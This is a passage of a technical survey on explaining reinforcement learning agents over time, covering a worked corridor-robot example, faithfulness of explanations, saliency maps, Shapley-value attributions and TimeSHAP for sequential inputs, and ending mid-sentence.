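# Explaining the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents and multi-agent systems over time

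## Agents, time and the things an explanation can target

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and changes how it acts to collect more of them. Such agents have mastered Atari games, Go and StarCraft II, and researchers also use the method to control robots and tune large language models (Cheng, Yu and Xing, *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). What an agent has learned is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, where nobody can read it directly. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to show people why such an agent acts as it does.

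Most explanation methods in machine learning deal with a single output, such as the label a network gives to one image. A reinforcement learning agent, however, makes a long sequence of decisions, and each decision changes the situation the agent faces next. The reward may come much later and may depend on what other agents do in the meantime.

### A robot in a corridor

As an example, a delivery robot works in a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A parcel is in square 1, and the drop-off point is square 5. The robot starts empty in square 3 and picks up the parcel automatically when it reaches square 1.

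The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means the robot's square and whether it carries the parcel. At each *step* the robot observes the state, takes an *action* (one square left or one square right) and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the immediate result. In this example, the reward is 10 for a delivery and 0 for anything else. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, either by fixing one action or by giving each action a probability. A good policy for this corridor is to go left while empty and right while loaded. Under this policy, the robot moves two squares left and then four right, delivering the parcel on the sixth step. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and its sequence of states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*.

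Agents generally aim for the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The *return* from step t onwards is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, the delivery on the sixth step is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, at the start. Chance can enter as well, since wheels slip and some policies choose partly at random. Training therefore aims at an average over the trajectories τ that a policy π produces, the *expected discounted return*:

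$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

A *value function* gives the expected return from any chosen starting state. The value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. A loaded robot's value is therefore 10 in square 4, 9 in square 3 and 8.1 in square 2, and values keep falling with each step further from the delivery, down to 5.9 for the empty robot in square 3. An *action-value* is the expected return when the first move is also fixed. If the empty robot wastes a move by going right and only then follows the policy, it delivers on the eighth step, and its expected return drops to about 4.8. These numbers are convenient, but they don't show when the rewards arrive.

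A learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the policy. It often starts from more or less random behaviour and adjusts the policy as the agent gains experience. For the corridor, the policy can be a table with one row per state. Camera images have too many possible states for a table, so a neural network represents the policy instead.

A learning algorithm and a person seeking an explanation both have to work out which actions led to an outcome. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) gives the example of chess, where a player receives no reward until the game is over, and then gets 1 point for winning, loses 1 for losing and gets nothing for a draw. The final move alone did not earn that reward, and working out which earlier moves contributed is the *temporal credit assignment* problem. Training can handle this problem well enough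 to improve the policy without producing a statement of which moves mattered.

### Hidden information and memory

Suppose the robot's sensors detect which square it is in but not whether it holds the parcel. In square 3, it then receives the same *observation* whether it is empty or loaded, even though it should go left if empty and right if loaded. Researchers call this *partial observability*. Maisonhaute and colleagues point out that even knowing the best policy perfectly would not help here, because the agent cannot tell which state it is in.

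Memory solves the problem, because a robot that remembers visiting square 1 can work out that it is loaded. More generally, the best action under partial observability depends on the history of observations and actions. *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) names recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal summary forward from step to step, as a common way to retain that history. Memory also complicates explanation, because whatever determined the agent's current action may no longer be in its current input.

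### Several agents at once

If a second robot enters the corridor, and the corridor is too narrow for the two to pass, whether a move succeeds depends on what both robots do. The next state and the rewards therefore depend on the *joint action*, which consists of one action from each agent. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) defines the *joint policy* as the policies of all the agents together, π = (π₁, …, πₙ). The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each of N agents has ten possible actions, there are 10ᴺ joint actions.

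Each robot is also part of the other's environment, and that environment changes because both are learning. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. Paper is the best reply to an opponent who always plays rock, but only until the opponent learns to play something else, even though the rules stay the same. An explanation of one agent's choices may therefore hold only for the other agents as they behaved at the time.

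Shared rewards make it even harder to tell which agent was responsible for an outcome. In another of their examples, two agents collect resources on a grid for a common score. Agent A sees a resource but walks away from it just as agent B picks one up. The score rises, and A's learning algorithm may reinforce walking away.

Interaction can also produce patterns that nobody designed. Two corridor robots might settle into a custom in which the empty one always backs up for the loaded one, though neither policy contains a rule about which goes first. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) reserves the term *emergent behaviour* for group-level patterns that arise from local perception and interaction and that no robot's program or central controller prescribes. A formation that a central computer dictates is collective behaviour but not emergent.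 Conventions and norms can also emerge among language-model agents, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has a chapter on this. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) argues that emergent behaviour does not belong to any individual agent, so studying either corridor robot alone would miss the custom.

### What counts as an explanation

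*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) calls a setting static when a system maps one input to one output, y = f(x), and the explanation concerns only that pair. A *static explanation* is often an *attribution*, a set of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A *saliency map* shows these scores over an image. An agent's success or failure is a property of its whole trajectory, and many of the questions people have about an agent also concern the whole trajectory.

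The focus on static explanations goes back to early research on explainable AI, which took its direction largely from a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Much of that research concentrated on classifiers, as Baier, Keane and colleagues recall in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026). Researchers can also apply an attribution method to a policy network, and it may well show which features pushed the robot left in square 3, but not how going left serves the delivery or how the agent would deal with what might follow.

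People who ask "why" usually have an alternative in mind. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a burned barn to introduce *contrastive questions*, which ask why one thing happened and not another. "Because there was oxygen in it" is true but useless, since the person wants to know why this barn burned when other buildings nearby did not. A lit cigarette in the hay answers the question because the other buildings had no such thing. Philosophers call the event the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*, and a different foil calls for a different answer. If the question is why the robot went left and not right, the answer is that the parcel lies to the left. If the question is why it went left from square 3 now, when it will go right from the same square four steps later, the answer is that it isn't carrying the parcel yet and will be by then. The action-values of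 5.9 and 4.8 also favour going left, but they don't refer to the parcel.

An explanation can satisfy its reader and still be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. The gap between them can be very wide. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, had language models explain three policies for Crafter, an open-world survival game. They scored each explanation by deriving predictions from it about what the policy would do in altered situations, and then running the policy. Explanations from language models that did no checking scored about 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, and only 14 to 18 per cent of their predictions came true. Making the language model reflect on its own draft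 brought no real gain. Testing the draft's claims on the policy itself, and rewriting accordingly, raised the figure to 46 per cent. (Each explanation generates its own predictions, so these percentages compare methods; they do not give the share of true statements in an explanation.)

Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy, as the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses. One common test deletes the inputs that the explanation names and checks whether the model's output changes. Another keeps only those inputs and checks whether the output stays the same. These tests can disagree. For example, two of the robot's sensors might both register the parcel while an explanation names only one of them. If only that sensor is kept, the decision stays the same, so the explanation passes.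 If that sensor is deleted, the decision still stays the same because of the other sensor, so the explanation fails. Calling an explanation faithful therefore means little without naming the test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these two tests, and a third that compares predicted with actual changes in output, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

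All of this concerns *post-hoc* explanation, which explains a trained network without changing it. The alternative is to build the policy in a readable form, such as a set of rules, a short program or a *decision tree*, a series of branching yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The corridor policy is a tree with one question, "loaded or not?" A *surrogate* is a compromise, a readable copy trained to imitate an opaque policy. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that make a surrogate. A surrogate's value depends on how closely it imitates the original, which *ReShap* (2026) measures as the percentage of states in which the two choose the same action. This is a sensible start, but a surrogate that agrees in almost every state could still choose the wrong action in the few states that decide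 an episode.

A readable policy can also fail to show what an agent will do over time. An ordinary decision tree shows only the agent's current action, while people think in plans, as Hirota, Sane and Paleja (2026) observe in *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees*. Their trees output several future actions along with the current one. The best of these trees matched neural-network policies in three of four simulated environments, with up to 80 per cent fewer parameters.

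### Five targets

Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys of the field and sorted the methods by *explanation target*, which is what a method is meant to explain. They distinguish this from the *explanation source*, the information used to explain it.

| Target | Typical question | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Why did the agent choose this action at step 82 of episode 137? | 105 |
| Trajectory | Which steps of episode 137 were critical for the outcome? | 11 |
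| Policy | How does the agent make decisions in general? | 192 |
| Objective | What is the agent optimizing? | 3 |
| Learning | Why did the policy gradually become what it is? | 17 |

Trajectories account for 11 of 328 entries, or about 3 per cent, though the percentage is rough because a paper can fall under more than one target. The latest version of Saulières's survey, one of the three, shows a similar pattern. It lists 13 works on sequences, the fewest for any of its targets, from a literature search that stops at 2024. Six of the 13 compare what happened with an alternative sequence, four pick out the important moments, and three make the actions themselves easier to understand.

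These counts need to be read with the distinction between target and source in mind. Saulières files 13 works that show people stretches of an agent's behaviour under "policy", because they aim to give an overview of the agent. Another 31 works are filed under "action" because they justify an action by its expected consequences. Time therefore figures in more works than the count of 11 suggests, mostly as evidence about something else. Few works address how a particular run came to end as it did, which is the question an accident investigator would ask first.

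More targets can be added to this list. Rachum and colleagues themselves propose one, a recurring pattern of action that the user defines as a measurable quantity. Baier and colleagues include the environment as a target, because a robot may fail due to its physical limits or an incorrect model of the world.

### Kinds of evidence

Methods with the same target can rest on different evidence. Suppose the two corridor robots meet head-on and the parcel arrives late. An investigator could score how much a robot's past inputs influenced the bad move. This shows what the network responded to but doesn't establish the purpose of the move. A model trained to forecast future outcomes can provide evidence of the purpose, provided its forecast is accurate. Recordings of earlier episodes would show whether the robots often block each other. To learn what would have happened otherwise, the investigator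 has to rerun the episode from just before the encounter with one move changed, which usually takes a simulator.

The investigator can also look inside the network with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact from the network's internal activity. A probe might detect whether the robot has registered the parcel, but this would not establish that the policy uses that fact. Altering the activity and watching whether the action changes is a much stronger test. Kim and colleagues similarly distinguish tools that run the policy itself under changed conditions from tools that only approximate it. Since two robots caused the delay, the investigator may have to vary both policies together to find out what each contributed. If the agents were language models working through other software, the investigator would start with the log of their messages, actions and results.

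## Tests of explanations that cover one decision

Saliency maps and Shapley attributions, which both score the parts of the input behind a single decision, are an obvious first thing to try on an agent. A policy network outputs one number per action, much as a classifier outputs one per class, so both methods run on it with hardly any change. However, it is easy to read too much into their results.

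### How to make a saliency map

Suppose the corridor robot watches the corridor through an overhead camera. Its policy network turns each image into two numbers, one for left and one for right, and the higher number wins. To make a *perturbation* map, a researcher blurs one small patch of the image, runs the network again and records how far the two numbers moved. The score of patch i is

$$S_i = \lVert z(x) - z(x^{(i)}) \rVert$$

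where x is the original image, x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the same image with patch i blurred, and z stands for the network's outputs. Repeating this for every patch gives a grid of scores, which the researcher lays over the image as colours. If blurring the parcel shifts the outputs a lot, the parcel lights up.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes other common ways to make saliency maps. A *Jacobian* map uses the derivative of the outputs with respect to each pixel, which measures how strongly a tiny change in that pixel would affect them. An *object* map is made by finding whole objects in the image, painting over each one with the background colour, and recording how much the action-value changes.

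In each case the researcher changes pixels in the image rather than the corridor itself. The camera would never produce an image with a smudge where the parcel should be. The network wasn't trained on such images, so its response to one may differ from what it would do in a real corridor with no parcel.

### How to make a Shapley attribution

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperated to earn it. The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for what it adds on arrival. Because the order of arrival affects the answer, the Shapley value averages over all orders. For player i in a set of players F,

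$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

where v(C) is the payoff that the group C earns without the others. To explain an action, the researcher treats the features of the state as players and the probability of the action as the payoff. This requires a value for v(C) when the policy has only some of its inputs. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, take the average of the policy's action probabilities over the states that the agent actually visits and that match the known features.

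The corridor robot passes through six states on its way to a delivery: empty in squares 3 and 2, then loaded in squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. It goes left in the first two and right in the other four. The task is to explain why it goes left on the first step, when it is empty in square 3.

- If neither feature is known, the probability of left is 2/6, or 1/3.
- If only "square 3" is known, it is 1/2, because the robot passes that square once in each direction.
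- If "empty" is known, it is 1, with or without the square.

"Empty" therefore raises the probability by 2/3 if it is added first and by 1/2 if it is added second, an average of about 0.58. "Square 3" raises it by 1/6 if added first and by nothing if added second, an average of about 0.08. The two scores sum to 2/3, which is the total rise in probability from 1/3 to 1.

The square gets a little credit even though the policy never uses it, because the robot's position carries some information about its load. If the researcher instead fills in unknown features at random, ignoring how features go together, the square scores 0 and "empty" gets the full 2/3. But this method also evaluates the policy for an empty robot in square 1, where the robot always picks up the parcel. Beechey and colleagues point out that the popular software package SHAP makes the same assumption that features are independent,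 and that earlier researchers had applied it to agents without discussing what the results meant. Both sets of scores are correct under their own definitions of a missing feature, so a reader needs to know which definition is in use.

### What a sound-looking step can hide

Both methods explain one output from the input at that moment. Attribution can also cover past inputs, but it usually still explains only one decision, and a run can go wrong in ways that are not visible in any single decision.

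One reason is that errors that are rare at each step become common over a long run. If an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that a run of 50 steps contains no error is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. Someone who audits the agent by picking steps at random would nearly always see a correct action with a sensible attribution, even though almost two runs in three contain a mistake. For 90 per cent of runs to be free of error, the agent would need to be right on about 99.8 per cent of steps. Real errors are rarely independent, and not all of them matter. For example, if the corridor robot wastes one move, it still delivers the parcel, two steps late.

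Other errors cause visible failures only several steps later. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system in which a perception error at step t constrains the reasoning at t+2, influences the choice of tool at t+4 and causes a visible failure at t+7. An attribution for step t+7 could accurately explain why the agent acted as it did in that situation and still miss the original error. Explaining each component separately doesn't solve this either. A saliency map for the vision module, attention weights for the language model and a log of tool calls have no common scale, so an investigator can't add them up to find the source of the failure. No experiment supports this argument, but the difficulty is familiar from debugging long pipelines.

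Zhu and colleagues also object to using Shapley values on the components themselves, because the formula needs a payoff for every subset of components, and a system with no perception module has nothing to plan with. This objection is a bit too strong, since a system that can't run could get a payoff of zero. But if every one of n components is indispensable, the formula then gives each of them exactly 1/n of the credit, which is useless for finding a fault.

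An agent can also be faulty without taking any single bad step. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender with access to millions of songs that plays Europe's *The Final Countdown* in response to 10 per cent of queries. The operators would want to know why, but the song is a reasonable choice each time, so explaining one of those choices would reveal nothing strange. The problem is how often the recommender plays the song, which no attribution for a single query explains.

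### Changing the game to check the map

By 2019, researchers were regularly using saliency maps to explain agents that played Atari games. One of the best-known examples came from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Strong agents open a tunnel at one side so that the ball can get behind the wall and clear bricks from above. Saliency maps can highlight the area around the tunnel, which seems to show that the agent is aiming for it.

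Atrey and colleagues examined how well researchers had supported such claims. In a set of 90 papers, they found 46 claims based on saliency maps, which came from 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims proposed a reason for the agent's behaviour, rather than just saying what it focused on. Only three came with any further experiment. Some would have been difficult to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

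They then tested three claims they had formed by watching saliency maps over many episodes. They used ToyBox, a set of rebuilt Atari games that lets a researcher set the position of every object. This meant they could change the game itself and have it draw the resulting image, whereas the saliency methods only alter pixels. Each claim took the form "if a certain object is salient, the agent has learned a certain concept, and this produces a certain behaviour", so that a test could show it to be false.

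In Breakout, they moved the wall of bricks and its tunnel sideways. An agent that recognises tunnels should respond to the tunnel wherever it is, but the saliency on the tunnel weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The on-screen score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to tell where it was in a familiar route. The researchers altered the display in four ways: they reset it to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Averaged over 50 samples, the saliency on the score hardly changed during the first 1,000 steps. The agent's rewards changed by different amounts depending on the alteration, typically because it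 died early. The correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. The agent evidently depended on the score somehow, but the saliency map did not show which changes would harm its performance.

The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. In 1,000 frames of play, most of the five enemies showed little sign of this. For one enemy, salience correlated weakly with distance in the expected direction (r = −0.28), but the correlation nearly disappeared (r = −0.03) when the researchers varied the distance themselves.

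In Breakout, the network might have learned to aim only at tunnels on the right, in which case a map that brightens only on the right would be accurate. The test also measured saliency, not where the paddle went. Still, the result undermines the inference that an agent has a general skill of finding tunnels because its map highlights one. The evidence covers two games, one training algorithm and agents without memory. Atrey and colleagues concluded that a saliency map is an "exploratory tool", good for suggesting hypotheses that then need their own experiments. This seems right, and the maps' poor record with human subjects gives no reason to trust them more.

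### Attributions and agent logs

A more recent comparison concerns agents built from language models. Chaduvula and colleagues first measured how stable attribution methods are on an ordinary classification task, sorting job advertisements into IT and non-IT. They altered the advertisements slightly and checked whether the methods still ranked the words in the same order of importance. The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ, where 1 means an identical order) was 0.86 for a simple linear model and 0.61 for a small neural network. These figures don't measure accuracy, since a method could produce the same wrong ranking every time. The higher figure also comes from the linear model, whose weights a person could read directly.

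They then examined logs of 50 agent runs on TAU-bench Airline, a set of customer-service tasks such as rebooking a flight, and 33 on AssistantBench, which involves finding information on the web. A separate language model, GPT-5, read each log without being told whether the run had succeeded. It marked the run against a rubric of six possible violations, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the task's state.

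In the airline runs, inconsistent state tracking appeared in 53 per cent of failures and 19 per cent of successes. Runs with this violation succeeded 38 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for runs without it. This fits the idea that small mismatches between what the agent believes and what is true build up until the agent can't recover.

However, the samples are small. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper's summary of results lists 22 failures and 28 successes. If the counts of 19 and 31 are correct, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio is 1.2 to 6.3. State tracking also stood out most among six categories, so part of the gap may be luck. Incorrect tool use was more common in the successful runs. On AssistantBench the ratio for state tracking was 0.9, but only two runs succeeded there, too few for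 any comparison.

A bigger problem with the claim that attribution failed to locate what went wrong is that Chaduvula and colleagues did not apply attribution to the agent's own choices during a run. To compare the two approaches, they reduced each airline run to its six rubric marks, trained a simple statistical model to predict success from those marks, and computed Shapley values for that model. The marks for state tracking and for whether the agent's actions matched the user's goal had the highest values. These values could not have identified a faulty step, because none of the six marks refers to a particular step. They also explain the statistical model, which was trained on GPT-5's judgements, rather than the agent.

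The Shapley values measured which kinds of violation best predict failure across many runs, while GPT-5 used the rubric to mark which violations a particular run contained, so the two methods were not really competing. Knowing which violations a run contained is clearly more useful to someone debugging that run. But the study does not report checking GPT-5's marks against errors that people had identified, so it's unclear how often the marks were correct. A fairer test would be to plant a known error at a known step and see whether each method could find it.

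### Attributing the return instead of the action

A defender of attribution can reply that the problem is the choice of quantity to attribute. The Shapley formula can divide up any number that depends on which features are available, so researchers do not have to use the probability of one action.

Beechey and colleagues show that the agent's value function is not a suitable replacement, even though it already estimates future reward. In one of their examples, an agent lives in a small grid where going north is the best action everywhere. Hiding its vertical coordinate changes neither its action nor its return of 8 from the starting square. Yet Shapley values applied to the action-value give the coordinate a score of −0.5, because learning the coordinate lowers the predicted return from 8.5 to 8. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, the method instead gives no credit to squares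 that matter. Every game ends in a draw, so the value is always zero and every square scores zero, including the two enemy marks that the agent must block to avoid losing.

SVERL-P hides features from the agent in the state under study, so the agent has to act on the remaining features. The agent follows its normal policy in every other state. The payoff v(C) is the agent's expected return under these conditions.

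A longer treatment by the same researchers, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separates three targets: behaviour (the action), outcome (the return the agent gets) and prediction (an estimate of that return). Applying their definitions to the robot's first step in the corridor, with γ = 0.9 as before, gives these scores:

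| Target | With neither feature | With both | Credit to "empty" | Credit to "square 3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of going left | 0.33 | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.08 |
| Outcome: expected return | 4.28 | 5.90 | +1.28 | +0.34 |
| Prediction: estimated return | 7.81 | 5.90 | −1.56 | −0.34 |

The fact that the robot is empty scores +1.28 in the second row and −1.56 in the third. With this information the robot can go the right way, which raises the return. But the fact lowers the estimate, because an empty robot is further from a delivery than a loaded one. Using the third row to measure how useful the load sensor is would therefore get even the sign wrong.

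A feature can also influence an agent's behaviour without affecting the outcome. Beechey and colleagues describe a car that turns right at a junction because a road sign points right, though the road to the left is just as short. The sign therefore gets credit for the car's behaviour but not for its return. In a simulated taxi task from the 2023 paper, outcome scores showed that giving the taxi the passenger's destination before the pick-up lowered performance. If the taxi has the destination but not the passenger's location, it becomes more likely to set off for the destination empty.

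Computation is a serious obstacle, because calculating exact Shapley values requires every subset of features, and each additional feature doubles the number of subsets. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the values instead. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where they could compute the exact answer, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. They also explained the actions of agents in versions with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training converged there as well, but nobody can compute the true values at that size. A low training error shows only that the second network has learned to match the approximations of the first. In one sample position, the scores looked sensible, giving credit to recent guesses that narrowed down the code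 and none to empty rows of the board. The researchers have not yet tested whether such explanations help people.

SVERL-P partly addresses the objection about time, because its payoff includes everything that follows from the decision. But it still credits features of a state and averages over possible futures. In the corridor, it can show that the robot needs its load sensor in square 3, but not that yesterday's parcel was late because the sensor failed on the second step.

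The recommender might be a better candidate. Rachum and colleagues suggest keeping SVERL-P's way of hiding features and replacing the return with a measure of the behaviour in question. For the song, this could be the average probability of playing it over a fixed set of queries D:

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}\big[\pi(\text{song} \mid o)\big]$$

The Shapley values would then show which features of the queries raise or lower that average. They haven't implemented the idea and expect exact calculation to be practical only up to about 20 features. Someone would also have to notice that the song keeps playing before writing down the measure.

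## Tracing a decision back through frames, sensor readings and text

An agent with memory may act on something it observed many steps ago, so researchers have extended attribution to score every input at every earlier step. The method depends on how those earlier inputs reach the network.

### How old inputs reach a new action

The simplest arrangement is *frame stacking*, in which the network receives several recent images at once. The robot policy in *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) takes six images per camera, three observations apart, so its input goes back 15 observations. Longer histories can sharply increase the computation and memory a policy needs, so *ContextVLA* (2025) looks for a more efficient way to process past frames.

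In a recurrent network, an old observation can affect the action only through the network's internal summary, or *hidden state*. Other networks use *attention*, which computes a weight for each item in view, such as a frame or a word, and mixes their contents in proportion to the weights. Some policies combine the two. In *MemJev* (2026), attention covers the instruction and the most recent frames, and anything older can influence a decision only through a recurrent memory.

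With stacked frames or an attention window, a researcher can alter an old input and run the network once more. A recurrent network takes more work because the researcher has to rerun it on the altered input and everything recorded since, so that the change passes through the hidden state.

### A cue, a corridor and a junction

Suppose an agent passes a coloured lamp that shows which way it should turn later. It walks down a corridor, loses sight of the lamp and reaches a junction, where it can go forward, back, left or right. Its probability of turning correctly depends on which of the two inputs, the lamp and the junction, it has.

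| Inputs available | Probability of the correct turn |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 |
| Cue only | 0.25 |
| Junction only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.95 |

The Shapley calculation averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. The cue adds nothing if it comes first and 0.45 if it comes second, so it scores 0.225. The junction adds 0.25 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes second, so it scores 0.475. The two scores sum to the whole rise of 0.70.

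A method that varies only the present frame leaves the cue in the agent's memory, so it compares 0.95 with 0.25 and attributes the whole difference of 0.70 to the junction. This correctly measures how much the present view matters to an agent that remembers the lamp, but a reader would probably conclude that the lamp played no part. Another common method, *leave-one-out*, removes each input in turn from the full history. It attributes 0.45 to the cue and 0.70 to the junction, which add up to more than the rise they are meant to explain because the inputs are useful mainly in combination.

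In real histories, neighbouring frames also look nearly the same. If the lamp is visible in two frames and either one is enough, leave-one-out gives both frames zero. The lamp's Shapley score also falls, because the lamp now gets credit only when the junction is added before every frame that shows the lamp. With n such frames, their combined score is 0.45/(n + 1), which is 0.15 for two frames and 0.045 for nine, even though the agent relies on the lamp exactly as before. Treating the nine frames as one block brings the score back to 0.225. The choice of time unit can therefore affect the scores as much as the choice of formula.

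### Video frames

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) made perturbation maps of agents with recurrent memory, but blurred patches only in the current frame.

To test the maps, they added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that showed an expert agent's most probable move. Some agents trained with these hints, while control agents trained with random pixels in the same place. The two groups played alike, but their maps were clearly different in all three games tested. This is good evidence that the maps can find something in the current frame that an agent relies on, but the test didn't cover earlier frames.

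The limitation affects one of Greydanus and colleagues' best-known findings. Before the agent's winning shot in Pong, the map showed little besides the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent with a precise series of moves. They may be right, but the map doesn't rule out that the agent's memory held the ball's path from earlier frames, in which case blurring the ball in one frame would have changed little.

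They did run a preliminary test of memory, shrinking part of the recurrent state by 1 per cent and measuring the effect on the policy. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was greatest just before the ball reached the paddle, but they acknowledged that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Shrinking the whole memory also can't identify which earlier frame mattered.

Blurring patches in earlier frames as well is the obvious extension, but the computation grows quickly. The 80-by-80 images, sampled every five pixels, need 256 blurred versions per frame. One action with 100 frames of history therefore needs 25,600 versions, and the recurrent network has to process the rest of the history again for each.

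Attention weights take little extra computation to obtain, because the network calculates them anyway. Cheng and colleagues describe agents with built-in attention, including a 2019 agent by Mott and colleagues that repeatedly queries the image and produces a map of where it looked. But attention weights need not show what caused a decision. If two frames both show the lamp and the network encodes them identically, it could put 90 per cent of the weight on either one and pass on the same mixture. Later layers can also discard what attention has retrieved. A high weight is a reason to test a frame by altering it, much as Greydanus and colleagues did with the current frame.

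### Sensor readings

The best-known method for sequences of measurements is *TimeSHAP*, which comes from bank security. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) used it to explain a recurrent network that scores each payment for fraud based on the customer's logins, payments and changes to account settings. This network isn't a reinforcement learning agent, but it also makes repeated decisions from a hidden state.

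TimeSHAP scores the events and features behind a network's decision by altering the input sequence. It arranges the history as a grid, with a row for each feature and a column for each event, replaces chosen rows or columns with average values from the training data, and runs the network on the altered sequence from the start. Shapley values over the columns score the events, and values over the rows score the features. TimeSHAP also scores the individual cells where important rows and columns cross. Freezing the hidden state and varying only the current event, which the paper also considers, would give the past no credit, and treating the hidden state as one extra input would give the whole past a single score.

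On average, the latest event accounted for 41 per cent of the fraud score. In one history of 286 events, the current payment contributed 0.001 to a total score of 0.84, while a change of account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. A login and several payments followed the change, a familiar pattern when someone steals an account.

Long histories are a serious problem for TimeSHAP. The median history had about 139 events, and so about 2¹³⁹ subsets, of which TimeSHAP sampled 32,000. Bento and colleagues therefore grouped the older events together once their joint score fell below a threshold. This cut the median to 14 units and made exact calculation possible for 58 per cent of histories, up from 10 per cent. However, older events with large scores of opposite sign could cancel out within the group and be missed. Even after grouping, the standard deviation of the scores across ten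 runs was about as large as their mean, so a single run on a long history is not enough to rank events with similar scores.

Fraud analysts recognised the patterns that TimeSHAP found. A high score for customers' age also prompted an audit, which confirmed that older customers got more false alarms. These results are useful, but they don't directly test whether the network depends on particular past events as much as the scores suggest.

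Altering a history, like blurring an image, can produce an input that the model would never otherwise receive. The problem is worse for agents because their later observations depend on their earlier actions. If a researcher deletes the pick-up from the corridor robot's history but keeps the rest, the robot appears to walk right without a parcel, which its policy never does.

TimeSHAP explains one output at a time. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024), a study of intensive-care patients, adapted it to explain the output at every step in terms of all the inputs up to that step. Explaining an agent that acts continually also requires an explanation at every step, which takes correspondingly more computation.

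*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) shows how far such scores can go wrong. The team generated artificial series with 50 features and 50 time steps, and chose which features carried the useful signal at which time steps, so the correct answers were known. They trained several kinds of network to classify the series, kept those with over 95 per cent accuracy, and applied about ten saliency methods. Because they had generated the data, they could replace masked values with fresh ones from the original distribution and avoid unnatural inputs.

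The methods generally found the right time steps but not the right features within them. When a step mattered, nearly every feature in it scored highly, and in many cases the results were little better than random. Applied to a robot, such a method might show that something at step 12 was important but not which sensor picked it up. The methods whose top-ranked cells (individual features at individual time steps) reduced accuracy most when masked often had the lowest precision and recall, so doing well on a deletion test did not guarantee that a method had found the right cells.

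Ismail and colleagues improved saliency maps by scoring time steps and features separately. They masked each whole step, measured how much the saliency map changed, and then masked single features only in the steps that mattered. They multiplied the two scores to produce the new map. On one dataset with a moving signal, this raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.225 to 0.335 for simple gradients. That is still far below the maximum of 1, and the method needs many more runs.

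Sometimes a researcher only wants to know how far back an agent looks. Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, proposed a single number for this. They use derivatives to measure how strongly each past observation affects later outputs, average over those outputs to get a weight wₜ, and then average the distance to the end of the window, T:

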